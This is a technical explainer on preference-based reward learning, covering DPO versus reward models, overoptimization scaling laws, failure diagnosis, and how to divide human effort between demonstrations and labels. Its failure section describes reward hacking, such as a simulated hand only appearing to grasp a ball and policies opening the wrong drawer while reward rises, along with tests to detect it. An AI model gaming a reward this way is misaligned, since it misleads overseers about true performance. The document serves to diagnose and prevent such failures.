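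Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the implied reward's dependence on exact wording. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four phrasings of each. When the answers were paraphrased, the separate reward model always chose correctly, while the implied reward did so about 2% of the time. The separate model scores the network's internal summary of an answer, which mostly reflects meaning. The implied reward is calculated from the probabilities of the answer's specific tokens, and training can lower the reward of a good answer whose tokens differ from those in the training answers. On entirely new subjects such as code, however, the implied reward did as well as the separate model or better.

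This undermines one step in the argument of Swamy and colleagues, that a reward written as token probabilities is as hard to learn as the policy itself. It doesn't dispute their experimental result but offers another explanation for it, since a policy's new answers contain a lot of new wording. The overlap test can't separate the two explanations because ROUGE-L measures overlap in exact words. The two-word test gives somewhat more support to Swamy and colleagues. Both tests are small experiments on one task, and the advantage probably has more than one cause.

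*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* attributes the gains to training on the policy's own answers and actively making bad ones less likely. Swamy and colleagues reply that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, because the labels on those answers come from a reward model that learned from the old data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning did better when the reward model could represent the true reward but the policy was too limited to be optimal, while DPO did better when the reward model was the limited one. It also found that fitting a reward alone takes fewer labels than DPO, which supports the central claim of Swamy and colleagues.

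Judging can also be hard. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 32-billion-parameter model as a judge improved its accuracy by 10%. The same training hardly helped a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and a policy of that size gained nothing further from it. Judge size mattered much more for mathematics than for summarisation, presumably because checking a mathematical argument takes more skill than recognising a decent summary. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models verified facts better than they generated them only when their exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

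### Where the sequence stands

Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models, including GPT-4, almost always fitted a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before answering, were also trained with reinforcement learning on their own answers.

Developers still train language models on demonstrations before fine-tuning them against a reward, but that reward now comes from programs that check answers, written rubrics and language models that act as judges, as well as from preferences. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, for example, the policy learned from a judge trained on the policy's own answers, much as the Atari reward model trained on clips of the current policy. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), a small model first imitates examples of which specialised agent should handle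 a request, and is then rewarded for the quality of the documents that the chosen agent retrieves.

Training on new answers is also more clearly worthwhile when rewards can be checked, because each check adds information that the old data did not contain. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge computer code and measured how well they picked the best of several candidates. GRPO, which learned from new attempts throughout, led DPO on a fixed dataset by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but by fewer than 7 at 14 billion. Collecting new pairs between rounds of DPO is a compromise that takes less compute. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), this works much better than using one fixed set.

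The source of demonstrations has changed as well. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that search for and combine information, calls the cloning stage a "cold start" for reinforcement learning. Hand-written demonstrations of long searches are expensive, so developers generate them automatically, either by taking successful runs from stronger models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 or by letting a model repeatedly train on its own output. With the first approach, the demonstrator is usually better than the learner, which avoids the problem that the Atari agent had in Enduro, but the clone may copy the stronger model's mistakes.

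### How much cloning to do first

In the two OpenAI studies, Stiennon and colleagues went through their summaries once, while Ouyang and colleagues went through their much smaller set 16 times. In the second study, the loss on held-out answers began to rise after the first pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the team chose the final version by reward score instead of loss. Counting repeats, the two models were trained on broadly similar numbers of examples, about 117,000 and 204,000 respectively.

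But those ratings measure only the clone, and the robot experiments showed that longer cloning can leave a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. A little cloning may sometimes be enough. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), cloning mainly teaches the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. Without them, the program that computes the reward can't reliably find the answer. A model that already knows the subject may need little more than this, while one that almost never succeeds needs demonstrations of the task itself. A practical way to choose how much cloning to do is to save several versions along the way, sample many answers from each, and run a short trial of reinforcement learning from the most promising ones.

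## How the method fails and how to detect it

A policy can train smoothly and earn more predicted reward every round but still behave badly. The right fix depends on the cause, and several causes look the same on a training curve.

### Predicted reward rises while the score falls

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the reward model's score while its true quality falls. To test for it, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their best run in each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it for 50 million steps. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a frozen reward model should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the single run plotted for each of these three games, predicted reward climbs steeply and the game score collapses.

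The frozen reward model was trained on clips from a different policy, so a new policy reaches situations that none of those clips showed. Imprecisely timed rewards also create loopholes. If the model gives reward as the character climbs towards a key, for example, a policy could collect more reward by backing away and climbing again, without ever taking the key.

In the original runs, scores sometimes dropped while predicted reward rose, but they recovered because annotators kept labelling the policy's current behaviour. If an exploit takes up 20% of the policy's play, 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of random pairs show it in exactly one clip, so about eight of the 26 labels in the fiftieth round count against it. An exploit that takes up 1% of play appears in only about one such pair every two rounds, but it does little harm at that stage. The correction also weakens if the exploit takes up all of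 the policy's play, because both clips then show it and the annotator marks them as equal. Pairing some new clips with older ones avoids this.

New labels cannot help when annotators don't see what is wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites an example from Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. More labels from the same camera would have reinforced this behavior, whereas a second camera or a touch sensor would have revealed that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

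To detect reward hacking, trainers can have people judge complete runs at regular intervals, without seeing the predicted reward, and plot their judgments against it. If the two diverge, the reward model needs new labels before training continues.

### Quality peaks and then declines

Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised before this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and defined true quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The team then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the large model's score. With reinforcement learning, true quality followed

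$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down later. The peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at 1.36 when $d$ = 2.7, returns to its starting level at $d$ = 7.4 and keeps falling after that.

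Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than chance, and training on the same labels four times didn't help. That threshold doesn't apply to Atari, where about 1,100 labels were often enough. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty didn't improve quality at a given distance, so it had much the same effect as stopping early, although the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

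The formula also gives an estimate of how much relabelling helps. If new labels restart the curve after each of $k$ equal rounds, the final score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. In the example, four rounds would raise the gain at $d$ = 7.4 from zero to 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reward model overoptimization fits these methods too, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

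Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}.$$

One study trained current reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best quality each reward model could deliver followed the predicted curve closely. But for the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of the logarithm.

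Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 more units of divergence, so labelling one large batch gives a trainer little extra room to optimise. The rule applies to labels collected in advance, and it is an open question how much more a trainer would gain by labelling the policy's behaviour as it improves. Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of running reinforcement learning, and they used no human labels.

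### Success rises together with one kind of failure

A falling score at least gives a warning. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that can hide behind a rising one. They cloned a policy that should open the middle drawer of a cabinet and fine-tuned it against different rewards. The table shows how often it opened the middle drawer, and how often it failed at that and opened the upper drawer further instead:

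| Reward used for fine-tuning | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (cloned policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Robometer, the general reward model described earlier, passes the two checks that trainers usually make but barely distinguishes successes from openings of the wrong drawer. Success rose during training, and the model scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were clumsy attempts that moved nothing and were easy to recognise. When the failures were all wrong-drawer openings, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

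The formula for the best KL-penalised policy explains this. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{r/\beta}$, so light optimisation makes an outcome more common whenever its average reward is above the average over all runs. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 for all runs together, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Wrong-drawer runs therefore become more common even though they score slightly below successes. With β = 0.5, and if every run is assigned its group's average reward, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures.

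A trainer can therefore check a reward before using it:

1. Run the cloned policy 100 to 500 times.
2. Have a person or a simulator sort the runs into successes, plausible-looking failures and other failures.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if the plausible failures score above the average of the runs they could replace.

This rule was right in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made the prediction before training in seven of them. In a stacking task with three cube arrangements, the rule correctly predicted the only one in which training would increase stacking of the wrong cube. The rate rose there from 20% to 69% of runs.

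Training more gently only slowed the problem, but changing the reward worked. After each run, a program moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score them. Moving the wrong drawer then earned no reward. Success rose to 31.3% and wrong-drawer failures stayed at 16.0%. This fix needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also made few wrong-drawer errors on the real arm.

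### The policy does what annotators reward, which isn't the task

In the Atari study, human labels led to better play than synthetic labels only in Beamrider, and to clearly worse play in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Each condition with human labels was run only once, so small differences mean little, but the reward models and the policies' behaviour show what went wrong in those three games.

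In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying. The policy became passive because the safest way not to die is to do very little. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit.

Although told to judge only the visible outcome, the annotators also preferred clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, perhaps to guide it. Such hints can backfire by creating what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the policy repeats the same fruitless behaviour.

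Suppose the reward model gives 0.05 for each step towards an unexplored door and nothing for a step away from it. With γ = 0.99, walking 20 steps to the door earns a discounted total of 0.91, while stepping forwards and backwards forever earns 0.05/(1 − 0.99²) = 2.5. Pacing in front of the door therefore earns more unless the room behind it offers enough reward to make up the difference. The Playhouse reward largely avoids this problem because it is based on changes in an estimate of progress, so a step back loses about as much reward as the step forward earned.

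This failure is hard to find by inspecting the labels, because they may be perfectly consistent. If a test version of the task has a true score, trainers can plot the reward model's total against it over long stretches. Otherwise, they can ask the annotators to explain some of their choices and ask whoever set the task to judge complete runs. Demonstrations guide exploration more safely than hints in the labels, because a recording shows how to go through the door instead of rewarding the agent for approaching it.

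### Progress stalls where reward is rare

The human annotators in the Atari study mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by adding errors to the synthetic labels. Errors at the human rate did little harm in most games but significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

Rare rewards make the difference. Suppose an annotator answers 10% of 1,000 pairs wrongly, and a wrong answer to a tie invents a preference:

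| Pairs with a real difference | Correct preferences | Reversed preferences | Invented preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 99 |

In the second row, false preferences outnumber true ones by eleven to one. The false preferences have no consistent direction and would cancel out in a very large dataset, but a network trained on a few thousand labels can fit some of them by using background details that happen to correlate with the labels.

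Showing annotators some pairs a second time, with the clips swapped, gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If each answer is wrong with probability $e$, the two answers disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, which is 9.5% for $e$ = 5% and 18% for $e$ = 10%. Close pairs also produce disagreement, so pairs with a clear winner work best.

Filtering out suspicious labels helps only when many are wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested a filter that discards labels when an ensemble's predictions strongly contradict the annotator. On walking and running tasks, policies trained with the filter lost about 2.5 points for every extra 10% of labels reversed, while those trained with a more sophisticated reward model and no filter lost 6.8. With an extra 30% reversed, the filtered policies scored 59.8 and the unfiltered ones 57.0. On robot-arm tasks with mostly consistent labels, the filter did no better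 on average than a similarly simple reward model without one, and it did worse on three of five tasks. The team thinks the filter discarded difficult but correct labels. When 5% to 10% of labels are wrong, getting a second opinion on the few pairs that show real progress is probably a better use of effort.

### The reward model is accurate but the policy is useless

A reward model can predict held-out labels almost perfectly and still have learned the wrong reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They took policies that had mastered simulated robot tasks, added random actions to get runs of varying quality, and labelled pairs of runs by the true reward. The largest training sets held all 52,326 pairs among 324 runs. They then trained a new policy on the learned reward and compared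 it with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: touch a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding: bring a spoon of food to a patient's mouth | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching: scratch an itch on a patient's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it. Fast joint movement had been slightly more common in good states of the training runs, and the policy took that weak correlation to an extreme. In Feeding, almost every recorded spoon had approached from the front, so the reward model learned that a smaller signed distance to the mouth was always better, not that the distance should stop at zero. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

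Tien and colleagues varied the conditions to see what makes such confusion worse:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** The more of them they removed in Reacher, the better the policy became. In Feeding this didn't help, because the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needed.
- **Noisy labels.** When about 3% of labels were wrong, policies got much worse although accuracy on new pairs stayed as high as before.
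- **Missing information.** In a separate experiment with Feeding, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward managed 99% without observing it.
- **Complicated goals.** More data and larger networks did not solve Scratching. An extra input that indicated whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved the policy.

They also tried two of the remedies described above. A penalty for leaving the training data made matters worse, because the policy learned to exploit the network that computed the penalty. In a preliminary test with 50 rounds of fresh labels on the policy's latest runs, the reward model's accuracy stayed high but the policy still performed poorly. This qualifies the reassuring result from Atari. The two studies differ in tasks, inputs and algorithms, and it isn't clear which difference matters, but fresh labels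 may not always repair a confused reward model.

A more recent remedy is to ask annotators *why* they prefer a clip. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on tasks in which a robot should always handle the larger of two cubes. In the training pairs for each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. A reward model trained on camera images of the pick-up task learned to judge by colour, so it predicted 83% of preferences correctly with the usual colours but 17% when the team swapped them.

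Hwang and colleagues convert each reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the network's internal representation. They train the network so that the part of the representation along that direction explains the preference and the rest contributes equally to both clips. They used four tasks, two in which the larger cube was red and two in which it was blue. When the colours were swapped, accuracy for picking was 96%, compared with 53% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons. In a version that used object positions instead of images, accuracy reached 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. All the experiments were in simulation, and a program supplied the reasons, whereas real annotators may give vague or mistaken ones.

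The colour swap is also a good test for any reward model. Trainers can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting, the background or the position of an unrelated object, and score the same behaviour again. If the score changes a lot, the reward model depends on that feature.

### More labels stop helping

If extra labels make no difference, poor demonstrations may be holding the policy back, as they probably did in Enduro. Suppose the expert's action in a recorded situation has value 4.0 and a better action has value 4.5. With a margin of 1, the large-margin loss is 4.5 + 1 − 4.0 = 1.5, and reducing it lowers the better action's value and raises the expert's. New labels can counter this effect only through the learned reward.

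Trainers can check whether the policy has overtaken the demonstrator by asking annotators to compare clips of the two. It has if annotators prefer the policy in more than half of the pairs where they state a preference. A short run with a weaker imitation loss will then show whether the policy can improve further or still depends on its demonstrations, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge. Poor demonstrations can also do harm through the reward model, as in Breakout, where automatic labels lowered the score.

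### Telling four causes apart

Ibarz and colleagues list four possible reasons for a low score: the reward model doesn't fit, the policy fails to maximise the reward, annotators make mistakes, or annotators want something other than the intended goal. The quickest way to narrow these down is to use the reward model to score a demonstration or another good run, along with one of the policy's runs of the same length.

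In the three tasks in the table above, the learned reward ranked the useless policy above the good one, so the reward was at fault. Tien and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a simulated two-legged runner with their largest dataset. The reward model scored the good policy at 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward at only 190, so the reward ranked the two correctly and reinforcement learning had failed to optimize it.

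If the learned reward is wrong, new labels on clips from the current policy show whether the problem is in the reward model or the labels. It is harder to tell whether labelers are making mistakes or judging by a different goal, and both can happen together, as in Montezuma's Revenge. Adding errors to synthetic labels at the human error rate shows how much of the performance loss mistakes can explain.

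| Cause | Typical signs | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model does not fit | Loss far above the minimum set by ties, or high accuracy on old pairs and low accuracy on new ones | Compare its predictions with new labels on the current policy's clips; change irrelevant features and score again | Fresh labels, with some new clips paired with old ones; more varied data; reasons for preferences |
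| The policy does not optimise the reward | Predicted reward stays low, and the reward model ranks complete runs as people do | Check whether a good run earns more predicted reward than the policy's own runs | A different algorithm, reward scale or exploration method; a weaker imitation loss if the demonstrator is poor |
| The labels are wrong | Annotators contradict themselves on pairs with a clear winner | Repeat some pairs with the clips swapped; add errors at the same rate to synthetic labels | Second opinions on pairs that show progress; filtering if errors are very common |
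| The labelled goal is not the intended one | Consistent labels, a good fit and high predicted reward, but complete runs that miss the point | Have whoever set the task judge complete runs; measure outcomes that the annotators could not see | Clearer instructions, longer clips, more camera angles; demonstrations instead of hints to guide exploration |

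## Dividing human effort between demonstrations and labels

Better demonstrations and new labels can fix many of these failures, but both take people's time. Ibarz and colleagues report how fast people labeled and how long the expert played in their Atari study, so we can compare the two kinds of effort in hours.

### The cost in hours

At 750 labels an hour, one label takes 4.8 seconds, enough time for a demonstrator to record 72 actions. The full budget of 6,800 labels takes 9.1 hours, and the smallest budget, 1,133 labels, takes 1.5 hours. Recording demonstrations took much less time, from 0.2 hours for the shortest set (10,475 steps of Breakout) to 1.4 hours for the longest (75,472 steps of Q\*bert). Even the full label budget covers less than 1% of the policy's 50 million steps of play, which would take 926 hours to watch.

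In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus the smallest label budget outperformed the full label budget without demonstrations, using 2.9 hours of human time instead of 9.1. The demonstrations would have been worth recording even if an expert's hour had cost five times as much as an annotator's. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed, with Enduro the clear exception.

Demonstrations save time partly because they make later labels more informative. If 95% of pairs are ties, an hour of labelling yields about 38 preferences. If a better starting policy reduces ties to 50%, the same hour yields 375.

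The benefit of more demonstrations levels off quickly, though, since training on half the recordings worked about as well as training on the full set. The five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge all scored between 32,300 and 34,900, so the expert probably followed much the same route each time, and the later recordings probably added few new situations. One game took the expert about four minutes, as long as giving 50 labels.

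These hours don't include all the human effort. They leave out the practice that the expert, a game tester, needed to play well. Annotators also had to be available throughout training. With a session every six hours, a full run needs about 42 sessions over ten days, each lasting about 12 minutes. Most of the results also come from a synthetic annotator. In Pong, a few synthetic labels were enough, but when people supplied the labels, extra ones improved play significantly. Real annotators may therefore need to provide more labels than the synthetic results suggest.

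### How demonstrations shrink the search in BRIDGE

The Atari results don't show how many comparisons each further demonstration saves. Macuglia and colleagues address this question in theory with their algorithm, BRIDGE, which has three stages:

1. Clone the expert, and use the same recordings to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. Draw a boundary around the cloned policy, wide enough that the expert's own policy very probably lies inside.
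3. Request comparisons only between runs of policies inside the boundary. Each time, choose the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, and drop policies that the answers rule out.

Every policy on the boundary is the same *Hellinger distance*, called the radius, from the clone. For two deterministic policies, the square of the Hellinger distance between them is the probability that a run reaches a situation where they would act differently. The radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ demonstrations, so quadrupling the number of demonstrations halves it.

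Regret measures what the search costs. If the best policy scores 10 on average and the two policies under comparison score 9 and 7, that comparison adds 10 − 8 = 2 to the regret. Policies close to the expert's add little if the expert is good. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, the regret bound described earlier is $\sqrt{T}$ times the sum of two terms, $\sqrt{\ln(1+T/n)}$ and $1/\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the expert's smallest nonzero visiting probability. The table gives both terms for 1,000 comparisons, with an assumed $\gamma_{\min}$ of 0.01:

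| Demonstrations | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The first 90 extra demonstrations lower the first term by 0.60, and the next 900 lower it by only 0.72.

The first term also gives a rough way to compare the value of demonstrations and labels. Starting from 100 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, a trainer could halve the term's contribution to the average regret per comparison with about 1,100 more demonstrations or about 6,100 more comparisons, so one demonstration is worth five or six comparisons. This ratio favors demonstrations in BRIDGE, where the annotator compares two whole runs and may take longer to watch them than an expert takes to record one. It is of little use for Atari, where a label covers two short clips. The calculation also treats an upper limit on regret as the regret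 itself.

### Where the theory departs from practice

The bound assumes that the expert's policy is optimal. If it isn't, more demonstrations can make the result worse, because the boundary tightens around the demonstrator's policy and excludes better ones. Macuglia and colleagues saw a similar effect on a simulated robot arm, where shrinking the radius helped until it excluded the good policies and regret rose.

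The analysis also assumes a limited number of distinct situations. For $|S|$ situations, $|A|$ actions, runs of $H$ steps and a probability δ of missing the expert's policy, the theorem's radius is at least

$$\frac{c\,(1+\sqrt{H})}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad c = \sqrt{4\,|S|^2\,|A|\,\ln(2nH/\delta)}.$$

One of the test worlds is a four-by-four grid with 16 situations, five actions and ten steps. Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, so with δ = 0.05 this radius would exclude nothing until the trainers had more than a million demonstrations. The experiments evidently used a much smaller radius. An Atari game has far more possible situations than the grid, so the formula is no use for deciding how many games to record.

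The experiments are more informative. In the grid world, the team varied the number of demonstrations and replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table shows the share of candidate policies left inside the boundary, averaged over 100 runs:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
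| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Adding demonstrations helps less when more of their actions are random. With clean demonstrations, going from 20 to 80 removes most of the candidates. With 10% random actions, there is almost no gain after 80, and with 20%, even 1,000 demonstrations remove hardly any candidates.

BRIDGE also assumes that people's preferences depend on a weighted sum of the features that describe each run. On the robot arm, features designed to resemble the true reward made learning much faster. General-purpose features could not represent the penalty for harsh movements, so no number of comparisons could separate policies that differed only in how harshly they moved.

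The tests in which BRIDGE beat cloning alone and comparisons alone were also favourable to it. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. In the two robot tasks, the experts were trained networks and every candidate policy was the clone or a noisy copy of it, so even the version meant to use only comparisons benefited from the demonstrations.

### Starting from a belief about the reward

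BRIDGE uses demonstrations to rule out policies, while Palan's DemPref uses them to form a belief about the reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) added a better way to choose questions and a rule for when to stop asking.

Both versions assume that a run's total reward $R$ is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a robot arm's distance from its goal and its height above the table. They also assume that a person demonstrates a given run with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where β reflects how reliable the demonstrator is. Suppose rewards A and B are equally plausible at first, and β = 1. If the demonstration has a total reward of 3 under A and 1 under B, the odds become $e^2 \approx 7.4$ to 1 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of about 88%.

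The program then chooses the comparison with the highest expected *information gain*,

$$\text{gain} = \text{program's uncertainty about the answer} - \text{person's own uncertainty},$$

with both uncertainties in bits. Suppose a person would pick the first of two runs 95% of the time if A is right and 5% if B is right. The answer is worth 0.71 bits before the demonstration and 0.34 bits after it. A question about two equally good runs is worth nothing, because the person can only guess. Palan's original criterion lacked the second term, and it gave a top score even to comparing a run with itself. In tests with real users, people found the new questions significantly easier to answer.

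The stopping rule sets a minimum information gain for each question and ends the session when no question meets it. If the minimum is 0.1 bits, the question above is worth asking at 88% confidence in A, but not at 99%, where it would yield only 0.04 bits. A trainer still has to decide how many bits justify taking a few seconds of someone's time.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking preference questions yields at least as much information as collecting them afterward. A demonstration is equally informative whenever someone records it, but a program can choose better questions after seeing a demonstration. The advantage was consistent but small in simulations. The theorem covers only demonstrations that don't depend on what the robot has learned, so it doesn't count against later recording demonstrations for situations where a policy keeps failing.

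Palan measured how many questions a demonstration replaces. In a driving simulator, one demonstration and 10 questions gave as accurate a reward as 30 questions alone. Matching that combination without a demonstration took 35 questions in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm. But with the arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan attributes to their lower quality. Three demonstrations as misleading as the one in the example above would raise the odds for the wrong reward to about 400 to 1. Each answer can shift the odds by a factor of 19, so one answer is enough to outweigh one bad demonstration, but outweighing three takes three answers.

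A budget based on simulated demonstrators can overvalue demonstrations, because real people can be worse at demonstrating. In Palan's study with a physical arm, 15 people each trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. Palan had chosen these numbers so that simulated people would do about equally well with either method. The real participants clearly preferred the robot trained with questions. Many had struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard, and some of the robots trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal.

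Choosing each question took about 45 seconds of computation, long enough for an Atari annotator to give nine labels.

A misleading demonstration does less harm when it informs a belief about the reward than when it sets a boundary around the cloned policy, because enough comparisons can outweigh it. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want autonomous cars to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves. A tight boundary around a driver's own behaviour would exclude the policy that driver wants, while DemPref could still find it through comparisons. Like BRIDGE, DemPref depends on having suitable features.

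### Splitting a budget for a language model

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) directly compared ways to divide budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between written answers and preference pairs, using language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They trained the models to imitate the answers, then mostly used DPO, which does not need a reward model.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples in total, using only written demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best splits usually consisted mostly of preference labels. In three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters of them demonstrations.

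Using the whole budget for preference labels and none for written answers worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The original model often gave answers without working, and 10,000 preference pairs did not reliably teach it the required step-by-step format. Using less than a tenth of the budget for written answers before preference training solved this problem and improved results by 15% to 20%. As in Montezuma's Revenge, a few demonstrations made the model's behaviour good enough for comparisons to be useful.

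Relative prices have a limited effect on the best split. Raghavendra and colleagues put the cost of a human-written answer at one to two times that of a human preference label, and they simulated ratios from one-fifth to ten. At most of these ratios, preference labels were still the better use of money after some initial behavior cloning.

A trainer can also buy labels from a model instead of from people. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimated that a human preference pair costs $1.30 and a pair written and labelled by language models costs one to two cents. They used each kind of data for both cloning and DPO. Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. With 10,000 pairs, costing $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result for two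 of three models on helpfulness, but for none on summarisation.

Training on small amounts of human data sometimes reduced performance. One model's summaries won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 42% after 6,000. With a $13,000 budget, in nearly all cases every mixture of the two sources did worse on average than the better source alone.

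These results don't show that people are worse judges, because the human datasets differ from the synthetic ones in their answers as well as their labels. The human summarisation labels also date from 2020, when models wrote weaker summaries, and a language model judged the final results. Even so, trainers should test cheap automatic labels before paying for a few hundred human ones, at least where a capable general model can already judge the task.

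### Where to spend the next hour

A short pilot can guide the split. One or two recorded runs are enough to fit a first clone, and 100 labels on its behaviour take about eight minutes. If nearly all the pairs are ties because the clone makes no progress, the next hour should go to demonstrations. The new demonstrations should start where the clone fails or show a different route, since another recording of the same route probably adds little.

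Once the policy produces attempts that people can tell apart, labels are usually a better use of human effort than more demonstrations, especially when annotators already prefer the policy's clips to the demonstrator's. If the task is hard to demonstrate, as with the keyboard-controlled arm, trainers should switch to labels after a single good demonstration. They should also save some of the labeling for later in training.

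To find out whether more demonstrations or more labels would help, trainers can train one policy with half the demonstrations and another with half the labels, then have people compare each with the original. Results vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. If halving the demonstrations makes no difference, doubling them probably won't either, and the same goes for labels. If neither makes a difference, the time is better spent on whatever is limiting the policy, such as the learning algorithm, a camera that misses the important event, or an imitation loss that ties the policy to a mediocre expert.
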